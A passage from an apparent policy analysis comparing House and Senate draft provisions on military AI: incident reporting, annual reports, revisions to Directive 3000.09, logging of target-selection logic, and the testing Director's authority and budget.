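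The House provision on incidents is more promising for testers. The department would have to collect reports whenever an AI system caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits, seriously reduced a mission's performance, or could easily have caused serious harm. If the drone's detector failed against new nets and the platoon missed a column, someone would have to report it. The law would protect people who report in good faith. After the most serious incidents, the department would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before continuing to use the system.

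The House Armed Services Committee text also requires an unclassified annual report from 2027 to 2031 with the number of incidents and the main trends. This would partly fill a gap in the Director's annual reports, which do not separate AI failures from others. A higher count would not necessarily mean more errors, because a unit that looked hard for them would report more than one that trusted its detector too much.

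The House would give the department a year to update its autonomy policies, including Directive 3000.09. The new rules would also cover AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force, which is close to what CSIS wants. Operational testing would have to match the risk of the mission. The department would also need procedures for "rapidly fielding" systems after major changes to their software, models or data. Testers could use these procedures to agree in advance on a short regression test for each retrained detector, but a programme manager could also use them to argue that a short test is always enough.

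The Senate committee's draft is stricter. It would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for verification, validation and testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their target selection. Testers could use these records to find out, for example, why an armed drone attacked the wrong truck. The draft also calls for a repository of failures and near misses.

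The Senate draft would make the Director responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. The wording is almost identical to the directive's, but the Barrier Removal Board could not waive the requirement if it became law. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not directly address the directive's existing waiver process, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still use it. The Director might also lack the resources to carry out the new duty. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut funding for the Director's office by two thirds.
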